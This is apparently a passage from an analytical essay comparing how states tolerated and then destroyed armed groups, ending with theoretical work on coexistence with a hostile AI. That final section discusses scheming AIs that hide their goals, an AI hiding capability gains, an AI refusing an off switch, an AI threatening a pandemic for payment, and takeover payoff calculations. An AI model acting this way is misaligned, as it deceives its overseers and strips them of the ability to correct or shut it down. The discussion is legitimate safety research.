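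The Kadyrovs offered rebels an amnesty and often a job in their own security force, the *kadyrovtsy*. Rebels who refused put their families in danger. In 2004 the separatists' defence minister, Magomed Khambiev, surrendered after the force seized dozens of his relatives. He later sat in the Chechen parliament. Moscow paid for more than 80% of Chechnya's budget in most of the following years, and it let Ramzan Kadyrov decide who benefited.

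Former rebels were effective against their old comrades. In *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, Lyall (2010) compared similar villages after sweeps by Russian soldiers and by pro-Russian Chechen units. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40% more after the Chechen sweeps. Lyall thinks this was because the Chechen units knew who the insurgents were and could make credible threats against their families. Moscow declared its counter-terrorist operation over in April 2009. Insurgents kept attacking, but the separatist war did not resume, and from 2022 Kadyrov sent thousands of men to fight for Russia in Ukraine.

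Kadyrov's forces formally belong to the federal police and National Guard but answer to him in practice. In 2015, after police from a neighbouring region killed a man in Grozny, he told his officers to shoot any outside police who operated in Chechnya without his knowledge. His chief rivals, the Yamadayev brothers, commanded another unit of former rebels that answered to Russian military intelligence. Gunmen killed one brother in September 2008, the army then disbanded the unit, and gunmen killed another brother in March 2009. Moscow had lost its main armed counterweight to Kadyrov inside Chechnya.

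Kadyrov has stayed loyal to Putin because Chechnya could not pay for his forces without Moscow's money, and because many Chechens whose relatives his men tortured or killed would want revenge if he lost Moscow's protection. Putin would risk a third Chechen war by removing him. Both men therefore have stronger reasons to keep the bargain than a written promise would give them, but a successor to either might not want to keep it. Ordinary Chechens have had almost no protection against Kadyrov's police.

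### Myanmar's border guard order

Myanmar's army had made ceasefires with more than a dozen ethnic armed groups since 1989 and let them keep their weapons, territory and businesses. In April 2009 the ruling generals told these groups to become Border Guard Forces under army command. Each battalion would have 326 men, about 30 of them regular soldiers, including one of its three senior officers. The groups' members would get army pay, and most of them would stay together in their battalions.

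| Group | Answer to the order | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New Democratic Army–Kachin | Accepted in 2009 | It kept its border businesses until Kachin rebels overran its territory in 2024 |
| Karenni Nationalities People's Liberation Front | Accepted in 2009 | Its battalions joined the revolt against the military government in 2023 |
| Democratic Karen Buddhist Army | Most units accepted in 2010 | One brigade refused and briefly seized the border town of Myawaddy; the others renamed themselves the Karen National Army in 2024 |
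| Kokang's army | Its leader refused; his deputy accepted | The army attacked in August 2009 |
| Kachin Independence Army | Refused | A 17-year ceasefire collapsed in June 2011 |
| Wa army | Refused | It kept its forces and its ceasefire |

The army formed 23 battalions, or about 7,500 men at full strength. The Wa and Kachin armies, each larger than that, did not join, so the generals mostly absorbed the groups that had worried them least.

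The army first punished a refusal in Kokang, a small Chinese-speaking district on the border with China. In August 2009 it sent troops to search the property of the district's leader, Peng Jiasheng, for an illegal arms factory. It then backed his deputy, Bai Suocheng, and took the main town, Laukkai, on 24 August. The fighting lasted only a few days, but about 30,000 people fled to China. Peng escaped, and Bai's men became a border guard battalion.

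Peng's army returned to attack Laukkai in 2015 and failed, then captured it in January 2024 as part of an offensive by three allied groups. By then the Bai family had grown rich from casinos and online fraud, and had lost China's tolerance because much of the fraud targeted Chinese victims. A Chinese court sentenced Bai to death in 2025. Splitting the group had given the generals control of Kokang for 14 years, but it had not ended the force that opposed them.

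The Karenni battalions show that an armed group can still change sides after many years on the state's payroll. Their men and officers had drawn government salaries for more than 13 years when they left together, after the 2021 coup had weakened the army and made it more hated.

### Whether integration prevents renewed war

Statistical studies have found little evidence that bringing rebels into the army makes peace last longer. Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), in *Rebel–Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, found no reliable reduction in the risk of renewed war, and noted that governments often carried out integration agreements badly or only in part. In *United They Fall* (2016), Krebs and Licklider advised outside powers to stop promoting integration. They think armies integrate successfully where politicians have already settled their differences, so integration is more a result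 of peace than a cause of it.

Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) were more hopeful after examining 16 settlements that promised to share or balance military power. They found that peace was more likely to last where the parties fully carried out those promises. But the parties may have carried them out because they already trusted each other, and a return to war would have stopped them from finishing. Both problems are hard to correct for with so few cases.

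These studies also tend to count very different arrangements as integration. In 2009 the Congolese army took in a rebel group, the CNDP, whose officers kept their own chain of command in the east. Many of them mutinied in 2012, formed the M23 rebel movement and captured the city of Goma. Burundi mixed Hutu rebels and the Tutsi-dominated army in the same units and allowed neither ethnic group more than half the posts. *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?* (Samii 2013) found that serving in the mixed army made soldiers less prejudiced. This is evidence that former enemies can serve together, though it doesn't prove that mixing prevented another war.

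Former rebels who join the army can use their position to demand money, even if they don't want another war. In Côte d'Ivoire, about 8,400 former rebels in the national army mutinied in 2017 and blocked roads in several cities. The government agreed to pay each of them 12 million CFA francs, or about $20,000.

### The end of Syria's Kurdish-led forces

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) fought Islamic State with American support and governed north-eastern Syria for years. On 10 March 2025 their commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with President Ahmed al-Sharaa that the SDF would join the state, but the two sides could not agree on whether SDF units would stay together. In January 2026 government troops took most of the SDF's territory, including its main oil fields, as many of its Arab fighters changed sides. The American envoy said the SDF's original purpose had largely expired. A new deal at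 the end of that month allowed the remaining fighters to enter the army in brigades of their own.

On 25 August, Abdi announced the SDF's "dissolution as an independent military force" (The Jerusalem Post, *Kurdish-led SDF dissolves to integrate with Syrian army*). Abdalla also reported the move and described it as fulfilling the integration deal (2026, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF is dissolved as fighters join state forces*). The state news agency presented it as the end of a 17-month process that began with the first agreement (Alalouni, 2026, *From agreement to dissolution*). Eleven days later, a Syrian official said the process was nearing completion (Arab News, 2026, *Syrian official to Asharq Al-Awsat*).

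Fighting decided the terms of the 17-month process that ended in the SDF's dissolution. The SDF refused to give up its separate structure while it held a third of Syria and had American protection, and accepted after losing most of that territory and protection. Its dissolution is therefore weak evidence that a strong armed group would agree to dissolve.

Abdi's announcement also leaves unclear how much power the former SDF commanders retain. If their brigades stay together in the Kurdish areas, they could leave the army, as the Karenni battalions did in Myanmar. Dispersing the fighters across Syria would make that much harder but also leave Kurds dependent on the government's promises. Days before the dissolution, *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* (Aldroubi, 2026) reported that Kurdish rights were not yet in the constitution.

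## Comparing groups that were tolerated and later destroyed

Syria's Kurdish-led commanders lost their separate army in 2026 but kept some of their units. Other tolerated groups have fared much worse. Sri Lanka's army killed almost the entire leadership of the Tamil Tigers in 2009, seven years after a ceasefire. Russia invaded Chechnya in 1999, three years after agreeing to settle the republic's status by negotiation.

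Toleration has ended violently in three main ways. Sometimes the state used a pause to build strength and then attacked. Sometimes the group abandoned its restraint first. Sometimes an outside event removed the group's protection, for example when a foreign patron lost interest. Most cases combined at least two of these.

### Sri Lanka's ceasefire with the Tamil Tigers

The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka, and by 2001 they had forced the government into a stalemate. On 22 February 2002 the two sides signed a ceasefire that Norway had brokered. In *Pawns of Peace*, an evaluation that Norway's aid agency commissioned, Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues (2011) give the fullest account of what followed. They had full access to the Norwegian foreign ministry's archives but could not interview the government that defeated the Tigers, so they know less about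 its intentions.

The government and the Tigers promised to stop offensive operations, and unarmed Tigers could enter government areas. A Nordic mission, with about 45 unarmed monitors on average, watched over the agreement. The Tigers kept their weapons. The agreement did not mark the front lines on a map or specify what the Tigers' navy was allowed to do, and both omissions led to clashes.

At first the Tigers gained more from the ceasefire than the government did. They opened offices in government territory and taxed goods entering their own, while the army stayed largely in its barracks. The advantage shifted to the government in March 2004, when the Tigers' eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away. The Tigers defeated his men within days, but they had lost thousands of fighters and suffered the worst intelligence leak in their history. Karuna's remaining men then helped the army.

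Sørbø and colleagues think the peace process itself set off the split. The government had hoped foreign travel would make the Tigers more willing to compromise, and Karuna said travelling had persuaded him to favour a settlement. But he was also facing accusations of taking money, so he had reason to prefer a political explanation. Eastern Tamils had long resented supplying so many of the Tigers' recruits.

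The government used the ceasefire to buy fighter aircraft, tanks and radar. Its recorded spending on foreign arms was lower than at the end of the previous war, so the purchases alone don't explain its later success. Better intelligence from India and the United States also helped its navy intercept the Tigers' supply ships. A former head of the monitoring mission thought the Tigers had about 7,000 fighters, far too few for the territory they held.

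In November 2005 the Tigers enforced a boycott of the presidential election among Tamil voters, which helped a tougher opponent, Mahinda Rajapaksa, win by less than two percentage points. They attacked soldiers almost daily that December and tried to kill the army's commander the following April. On 20 July 2006 they closed an irrigation gate at Mavil Aru, in the east. The monitors and a Norwegian envoy persuaded them to pull back, but the army launched a ground offensive on 31 July.

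The government that signed the ceasefire probably did not plan to destroy the Tigers. Voters removed it in 2004, and Rajapaksa had never been committed to its policy. By April 2006 his brother Gotabaya, the defence secretary, was telling Norwegian diplomats that military means could solve the country's ethnic and political problems. But late that year Rajapaksa's government still asked Norway to keep its channel to the Tigers open, because the outcome of the war was unclear. The aims of Rajapaksa's government seem to have grown as it won.

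Outsiders were slow to notice how much the balance had changed. In May 2007 the Norwegian mediators wrote that "all observers" thought nobody could win the conflict militarily. Two years later the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, was dead and his organisation no longer existed in Sri Lanka. The Tigers had held hundreds of thousands of civilians in the war zone as a shield, and the army shelled areas it had declared safe for civilians. A UN panel later found that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the final months.

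### Syria's de-escalation zones

The rebels in Syria's de-escalation zones had much weaker promises to rely on than the Tigers. In May 2017 Russia and Iran, which backed President Bashar al-Assad, agreed with Turkey, which backed some of his opponents, to reduce the fighting in four rebel-held areas. These were Idlib in the north-west, an area north of Homs, Eastern Ghouta near Damascus, and part of the south. The text, published by PA-X, describes the zones as "a temporary measure", initially for six months. According to *Russia, Turkey and Iran agree on the establishment of 'de-escalation zones'* (Rodkiewicz, 2017), Assad's government approved the plan and all the opposition groups rejected it. Russia later negotiated local truces with some of them.

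Fighting fell sharply at first. Omran for Strategic Studies, a Syrian research centre, found 97% fewer military operations in Idlib in May and June than in March. But ACLED, a project that records political violence, found that battles across the four zones increased again from June and had passed their April level by September. Even this short lull let Assad send his best troops, the Tiger Forces, to eastern Syria, where they broke Islamic State's siege of Deir ez-Zor after almost three years.

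The government then attacked the zones in turn. From late December 2017 it captured more than 300 towns and villages in and around Idlib. In February 2018 it renewed its assault on Eastern Ghouta, and it displaced more than 300,000 people in conquering the area. It took the zone north of Homs that May and the southern zone that summer.

Foreign governments could have made these attacks harder, but they had other priorities, and the rebels had little to offer that could compete. According to the Doha Institute, Turkey got Russia's approval to attack Kurdish forces in Afrin and in return made rebel factions join Russian-led talks, which freed Assad's forces to turn from Idlib to Eastern Ghouta. In the south, Russia and Israel agreed that Syrian troops could return if Iranian forces stayed away from the Golan Heights.

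The Doha Institute concluded that the zones had been a Russian ploy from the start, but it did so after most of them had fallen, when the sequence of events was easy to read as a plan. An Atlantic Council analysis is better evidence because it predicted, soon after the agreement, that the deal could help the government surround and defeat the rebels in Ghouta and northern Homs. Russia probably did intend to free troops for the east, but it may have decided on the later offensives only when Islamic State's collapse made them possible.

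Idlib was the exception, and it shows that an armed group can also use a pause to build strength. Turkey put its own soldiers there and in March 2020 agreed on a new ceasefire with Russia, after Assad's forces took part of the province. In late November 2024 rebels from Idlib attacked Aleppo, and by 8 December they had taken Damascus and overthrown Assad. Russia was by then fighting in Ukraine, and Hezbollah, which had helped save Assad earlier, had just suffered heavy losses against Israel.

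### Chechnya between its two wars

Russia agreed to leave Chechnya after failing to defeat its separatists in almost two years of war. All Russian troops were to leave by the end of 1996, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Alexander Lebed, the general who negotiated for Russia, announced that the war was over, according to Caucasian Knot, a regional news site. The *Khasavyurt Joint Declaration and Principles for Mutual Relations* (1996), published by PA-X, gave the two sides until 31 December 2001 to agree on their future relations and assigned crime, terrorism and reconstruction to a joint commission. It did not provide for foreign monitors or require the separatists to disarm.

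Hardliners in Moscow never accepted the accord. Klimentov's *Coping with Defeat*, which uses the Russian parliament's records to study how politicians reacted, finds that security officials and nationalists saw it as an unacceptable retreat, and that many wanted revenge. Losing the war did not discredit them, because much of the public blamed President Boris Yeltsin and the liberals instead. Yeltsin's government had also promised reconstruction money that it never planned to pay. Some Chechens also saw the accord as temporary.

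The separatists became weaker after they won. Aslan Maskhadov, who had signed the accord, won Chechnya's presidential election in January 1997, but he could not control rival commanders or the gangs that kidnapped people for ransom. In August 1999 two of these commanders, Shamil Basayev and a foreign fighter known as Khattab, invaded the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan. In September bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed about 300 people. Russia blamed Chechens and invaded Chechnya soon afterwards. Maskhadov had not ordered the raid on Dagestan, but it led to the fall of his government and eventually to his death.

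Russia was already considering military action before the raid. Sergei Stepashin, interior minister in March 1999 and later prime minister, said planning began that month, after kidnappers seized a Russian general. In The Moscow Times' *Stepashin Says War Planned In March*, he described a limited operation to occupy the land north of the Terek river, roughly a third of Chechnya. He said it would have gone ahead in August or September even without the apartment bombings. RFE/RL's *Watch List* (2000) reported his claims differently, saying that the plan was for a full-scale invasion and that Stepashin himself favoured occupying only the north.

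The Russian authorities denied Stepashin's account, and he had lost his post as prime minister to Vladimir Putin in August 1999. But he was admitting his own part in the planning, so he is less likely to have invented it. In an earlier interview on the website of the liberal party Yabloko, he said he had proposed a cordon and military strikes in March 1999 but had not received full support. Most likely, Russia was preparing a limited operation, and the raid and bombings gave Putin public support for a much larger war.

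### Hamas rule in Gaza

Hamas, an Islamist movement that rejects Israel's right to exist, seized Gaza from its Palestinian rivals in 2007. Israel blockaded the territory and fought several wars against Hamas, but did not try to remove it from power. Israeli officials expected that reoccupying Gaza would get many soldiers killed and leave Israel responsible for two million people. Some Israeli politicians who opposed a Palestinian state also found it convenient that Hamas kept the Palestinians divided.

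Israel and Hamas never signed a general settlement. Egypt mediated ceasefires after each round of fighting, and from 2018 Israel let Qatar send cash to Gaza for salaries, fuel and poor families. By 2023 Israel was also letting about 18,000 Gazans work in Israel. In August 2022 and May 2023, Hamas stayed out of short wars between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza. Many Israeli officials concluded that Hamas had too much to lose from another war.

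On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The New York Times later reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed plan of the attack more than a year before it happened but judged it beyond Hamas's ability. Israel had misread the group's restraint. A group preparing a surprise attack can behave much like one that has given up on war. Better terms may not change the plans of a group that wants more than to govern its territory.

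Israel had plans for fighting in Gaza, but there is no good evidence that it was about to stop tolerating Hamas before the attack of October 2023. After the attack, its government made destroying Hamas a war aim. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel had killed most of the leaders who were in charge when the war began, and Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths. Hamas still controlled part of the territory, so it was not destroyed to the extent that the Tigers were.

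### Wagner's mutiny and its leader's death

Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, began as an ally of the state. Russian law did not allow private armies, but the state paid and supplied Wagner to fight in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered such forces to sign contracts that would place them under its command. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had been feuding with the ministry for months, refused.

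On 23 June he began a mutiny. His men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. The next day Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered a deal under which Prigozhin would go to Belarus and Russia would drop the charges against him. His men could join the regular forces, go home or move to Belarus.

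Wagner then handed over its tanks and other heavy weapons, which were its main leverage against the government. On 23 August Prigozhin and Dmitry Utkin, Wagner's other founder, died when their plane crashed north of Moscow. American officials thought an explosion had brought it down. The Kremlin denied ordering Prigozhin's death, and nobody has proved who was responsible or when they decided on it. The state later took over most of Wagner's fighters and its African operations.

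The deal gave the government time to disarm and divide a force that might have fought if attacked on the road to Moscow. As Walter's work on disarmament would predict, Prigozhin had no protection once his men gave up their weapons. Lukashenko guaranteed the deal, but he depended on Russia and could not have enforced it.

### How the endings compare

| Group | What the sides agreed | How strength shifted | What set off the final attack | Did the state plan it? |
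|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Tigers | A ceasefire with monitors | Towards the state after the 2004 split | Tiger attacks and the closing of an irrigation gate | Probably by 2006, not in 2002 |
| Chechen separatists | Russian withdrawal, with status left until 2001 | The separatists divided; hardliners gained influence in Moscow | A raid on Dagestan, then apartment bombings | A limited operation, probably |
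| Rebels in Syria's zones | Temporary zones that outside powers set up | Towards the state as Islamic State collapsed | No single event | Partly, though how early is unclear |
| Hamas | Ceasefires and economic concessions | Hamas prepared in secret but remained much weaker | The attack of 7 October 2023 | No good evidence |
| Wagner | Safety for its leader and choices for its men | Towards the state as Wagner disarmed | The mutiny, two months before the crash | Unproved |

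A government's military build-up during a pause threatens a group even if the government signed in good faith. *Civil War Termination* (2013) argues that rebels often seek power because they expect a government to go back on its concessions once it regains its strength. Sri Lanka's government did attack after it recovered, but the Tigers had also been gathering recruits and weapons, and each side could cite the other's preparations to justify its own.

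Groups often went on using violence after it had stopped working. The Tigers' attacks had helped bring earlier governments to negotiations, but in 2006 new attacks gave a stronger army a reason to fight. The FARC's hijacking ended El Caguán after Colombia had rebuilt its forces, and El Salvador's gangs carried out their massacre when Bukele no longer needed their help at elections. Their leaders may not have noticed how far the balance of power had shifted, since it is hard for either side to measure the other's strength without fighting.

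A state that wants to attack can also choose which provocation to answer. Sri Lanka's army went ahead with its attack at Mavil Aru after the Tigers had agreed to pull back, and Russia had tolerated years of kidnappings in Chechnya before it attacked in 1999. So if a group abandoned its restraint just before an attack, that does not prove it would have survived by keeping to the deal.

Losing outside support was decisive for the southern Syrian rebels and important for the Tigers. India had tried to mediate in Sri Lanka's war in the 1980s, but the Tigers murdered its former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991. His Congress party returned to power in 2004, and India then privately supported the government's offensive against the Tigers. The European Union banned the Tigers in May 2006, after the United States and Britain had done so, and the Tigers lost part of their network abroad to anti-terrorist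 laws. Losing its supply route through Syria similarly weakened Hezbollah, though this happened after the group's own decision to attack Israel.

### How the United Wa State Army has survived

The United Wa State Army has kept its territory in north-eastern Myanmar since 1989, under both military and civilian governments. It began when ethnic Wa soldiers mutinied against the leaders of the Communist Party of Burma, and it made a ceasefire with the ruling generals the same year. It is the country's largest ethnic armed group, usually estimated at 20,000 to 30,000 soldiers. It runs its own courts and schools and collects its own taxes, and its leaders have made money from mining and, according to American prosecutors, from drugs.

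Terrain is part of the explanation. The main Wa region is steep hills between the Salween river and China, with few roads an invading army could use. The Tigers' last stronghold was on low-lying scrubland near the sea, where the Sri Lankan army and navy could surround them.

China matters more. The Wa region uses Chinese currency and phone networks, and analysts have reported Chinese-made armoured vehicles and anti-aircraft missiles in the group's arsenal. China wants a quiet border and influence over Myanmar's government, and a war in the Wa hills would send refugees into China. In return, the Wa leaders generally do what China asks. In 2025 they told allied groups that Chinese pressure would force the Wa to stop supplying them with weapons and money.

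The group's political aim is also easier for a government to accept than the Tigers' was. It wants a Wa state inside Myanmar, and it has not tried to take the capital or declare independence. After the 2021 coup it stayed out of the fighting against the army, although it had armed some of the groups that joined in. The generals could therefore put off dealing with it.

They have also had more urgent wars to fight. In September 2026 the army launched an offensive in the western state of Rakhine. Sai Wansai (2026), in *JUNTA'S 'MAJOR' OFFENSIVE FALTERS*, called it the army's most aggressive attempt in years to retake territory from the Arakan Army. In October the army was also fighting in northern Shan State and pushing into southern Kachin State, according to DVB's *Fighting erupts in northern Shan State as military pushes into southern Kachin* (2026). Attacking the Wa would open another front,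 against a larger and better-armed opponent.

These explanations are hard to separate, but the border guard order of 2009 offers a rough test. The Wa, the Kachin rebels and the leader of Kokang all refused it, and all held hills on the Chinese border, but the army attacked Kokang and the Kachin and left the Wa alone. Hilly terrain and a border with China were not enough to protect a group. Kokang's force was much smaller than the Wa's and its leaders were divided, while the Kachin had weaker ties to China than the Wa did. The army was less stretched in 2009 than it is now, so its other wars cannot be the main reason the Wa survived.

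The Wa army's position looked secure in 2026. Government negotiators visited its headquarters at Pangsang on 18 June, and a Wa delegation held talks in the capital on 3 and 4 August and met Myanmar's ruler, Min Aung Hlaing. According to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta, Wa Armed Group Hold Talks on Regional Autonomy*, the delegation promised to act against online fraud centres, and state media said the two sides had discussed Wa political aims within the existing constitution. A Wa spokesman would not confirm whether they had formally discussed statehood.

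Dependence on China also puts the Wa leaders at risk. *Wa Army Secures Border for China Sparking Local Anger* (Wong, 2026) reports that they angered local people by ordering their forces to lock down the Chinese border completely. The Bai family in Kokang lost power after China stopped tolerating it, and the Wa leaders have no other patron as strong. The Myanmar government might also become less patient with them if it won its other wars.

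### Why violent endings are easier to study

The Tigers, the Chechen separatists, the Syrian rebels, Hamas and Wagner are well known largely because their arrangements ended in war or an assassination. Studying only such cases can show how toleration fails, but not how often it fails. Few of the many deals and tacit understandings that Staniland describes have been the subject of a book or a commission of inquiry. In later work, Staniland warns against treating violence and conflict as the same thing. For example, a history of Myanmar's battles would barely mention the Wa region.

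Studying only failures also makes ordinary events look like warning signs. Myanmar's army grew greatly in the decade after the 1989 ceasefires but did not attack the Wa, though Sri Lanka's government had rearmed in much the same way after 2002. To learn how dangerous a build-up is, researchers would have to list arrangements when they begin and follow all of them, including those where nothing happens. The list would include the small armed group that runs Mongla, south of the main Wa region, which made a ceasefire in 1989, refused the border guard order in 2009 and kept its territory. Few people outside the region have heard of it, perhaps because so little fighting followed. It is far smaller than the Wa army, so a group can survive without a large force, though its Wa allies might defend it.

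Counting surviving groups also has a drawback, because states may stop tolerating some of them later. In September 2023, a list of long-lasting arrangements could have included Hamas, which had ruled Gaza for 16 years.

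## Theoretical arguments on coexistence with a hostile AI

Nobody has yet had to live with a hostile AI that people could not shut down, so there is no record to compare with that of armed groups. Arguments about whether such coexistence could last are therefore theoretical, and many use the bargaining models that political scientists built to explain war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these models to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can plan around what others will do, and that have roughly human-level power. He accepts Fearon's point that some deal should be better than fighting, but thinks people and AIs would be unusually likely to fail to reach one.

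### Why an AI may be harder to bargain with than a rebel army

People would know much less about an AI's strength than a government knows about rebels it has fought for years. Developers often measure AI systems with multiple-choice tests, and Goldstein points out that nobody can convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars against AIs to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as germs and poison gas, would not work on software. An AI may also behave differently in a new setting than it did in testing.

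Uncertainty can cause a war when each side overrates its own chances, but not when both are equally unsure. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better with an equal split. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AIs may analyse evidence differently from people, and because many people will assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools.

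Power could also shift much faster than it does between a state and a rebel army. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, and they can help design their successors. Goldstein also cites tests in which an ability appeared suddenly as models grew. Some of those jumps may come from the tests themselves, since marking answers only as right or wrong can make steady progress look abrupt. Real jumps would be especially dangerous, because two sides can adjust a deal more easily to a gradual change than to a sudden one.

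The most obvious concessions would shift power between people and the AI. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while giving up the switch would weaken people. The rebels Walter studied faced the same difficulty over disarmament. An AI that asks only to be left running is therefore asking for a large concession, because people would lose their main way of enforcing any other term.

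Goldstein's third worry is that the two sides would have no obvious limits at which to stop escalating. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by settling on conspicuous lines, such as a river or the ban on poison gas, which each expects the other to respect. Such limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities, in which case people could not offer to spare its cities in return for their own. Its data centres might even be inside human cities.

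Goldstein suggests creating such lines artificially. People could give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster to be destroyed if that city is attacked. But losing a cluster would matter less to an AI that can copy itself elsewhere, and a territory could become a safe base, as El Caguán did for the FARC. His proposal to cap improvements in AI capabilities addresses the shift in power more directly, but it requires people to detect improvements that an AI might hide.

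### Contract and property rights

Under present law an AI is property, and its owner may delete it at will. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this pushes both sides towards war. In its model, people and a misaligned AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing, while a war that both sides start leaves each with 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had stayed at peace. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a less hostile game.

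Salib and Goldstein reject the seemingly natural solution of giving an AI a right not to be shut down, which is roughly what a hostile AI would demand. They argue that the right would make the AI better off only by making people worse off. People would therefore always have a motive to revoke it, especially if the AI was growing stronger, and the AI would know this.

The right also works only under narrow conditions. In the model, people still make the AI work for them but treat it less harshly. Peace holds only if the AI gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back and people get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but no version of the right could work if the total were 4,000 or less.

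Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Courts could not enforce a contract not to go to war, because the winner could destroy the courts, but they could enforce small trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If each side gains 3 points per trade, then after 1,667 trades each would have gained 5,001 points, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

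This calculation assumes that a trade far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If each side values the next trade at 99% of the present one, an endless series of trades is worth only 300, which is less than the value of attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade, which is possible if trades are very frequent. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would care little about later trades, like the hunted cartel leaders in Castillo and Kronick's model. Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side would still attack if it expected the other to do so.

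Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But work permits for Gazans did not stop Hamas from attacking Israel, and an AI may have even less in common with its trading partners.

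Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans, nor face any risk" in attacking them. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to fit this description. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might hire them to maintain its servers, if doing the work itself would use up scarce computer chips. But people need energy to live, so if energy were scarce instead, the AI would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

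The plan would also deny AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep secrets, since each could upset the balance of power. A misaligned AI would have good reasons to break these rules, so the plan depends on people staying strong enough to enforce them.

### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

Some recent proposals describe narrower bargains that developers could offer without a change in the law. *Making deals with early schemers*, an online essay from June 2025, concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own goals while appearing to share their developers'. A developer could promise such an AI future resources if it admitted what it had been doing or helped with safety research. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from March 2026, argues for giving AIs what they want when that is easy to do.

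Such an offer would have to come early, while the AI's chance of a takeover is still low. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and has a 2% chance of achieving one if it stays hidden. Staying hidden is then worth 2, so a promised payment worth 10 is the better choice if the AI thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being paid. If its chance of a takeover rises to 15%, staying hidden is worth 15, which is more than even a guaranteed payment of 10.

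However, early on is also when the developer can most easily break its promise. The AI cannot sue, and the developer can take back the payment or delete the AI after learning its secrets. The Colombian fighters who disarmed in Putumayo could at least go to court. A developer could make its promise more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee with a legal duty to spend it as the AI wished. But the AI would still have to believe that the trustee existed. Developers control much of what an AI sees and often test it with invented situations, so it would have reason to suspect a trick.

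Payments could also encourage threats. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that AIs would have less reason to deceive people if the law let them pursue their goals openly. A critic replied in the comments that an AI paid not to release a pandemic could make the same threat five minutes later and demand far more. El Salvador's politicians had a similar problem with the gangs. Paying an AI for information or useful work carries less of this risk, because it doesn't reward a threat.

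### How much an AI would leave to people

Trade and payments both assume that people have something to offer or some way to do harm. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models what happens as these advantages shrink. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the result depends on three quantities:

- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people's help.
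- γ is the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output.
- x is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose the AI cares nothing for people, who need a share x. If it leaves them x and they cooperate, it keeps 1 − x. If bargaining fails, it gets θ − γ. It will therefore leave them x only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, that is, if x is less than 1 − θ + γ.

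| x | θ | γ | What the AI keeps if people get x | What the AI gets if bargaining fails | Could people get x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.93 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Yes |

In the first case, the AI would get 0.7 if it worked alone and nobody interfered, the same amount it keeps under the deal, so only the threat of damage gives it a reason to agree. This is close to what Lessing calls coerced peace, and that peace would end if the AI found a way to protect itself. The threat also weakens as the AI grows. Damage worth 10 is a tenth of the output of an AI that produces 100, but a hundredth of the output of one that produces 1,000.

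The third case shows how growth could help people. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for calculations, people need only 5% of the resources if AI makes each unit 20 times as productive in their hands. He accepts that growth reduces the resources needed to keep people. But an AI that is fully independent, has nothing to fear and doesn't care about people still loses something with every unit it leaves them, however small their share.

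Meeting the condition does not guarantee that people get x. In the first case the AI would accept leaving people up to 0.4, but if it had nearly all the bargaining power, it would leave them only enough to keep them working, or whatever they could keep if talks failed. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values, with γ set to zero. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but bargaining alone, without any care on the AI's part, produced one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

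The people who have leverage over the AI may also not share the benefits with everyone else. A small group that controlled all the advanced chips could do well while most people became poorer. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can make them compete, so that each gets no more than it would have had without a deal.

Under the plan for AI property rights, trade would keep the peace only while people had something the AI found worth buying, and in Mohseni's model the gains from trade disappear as θ approaches 1. Laws could still protect people after that, but someone would have to enforce them against the AI. If another AI enforced them, people's safety would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

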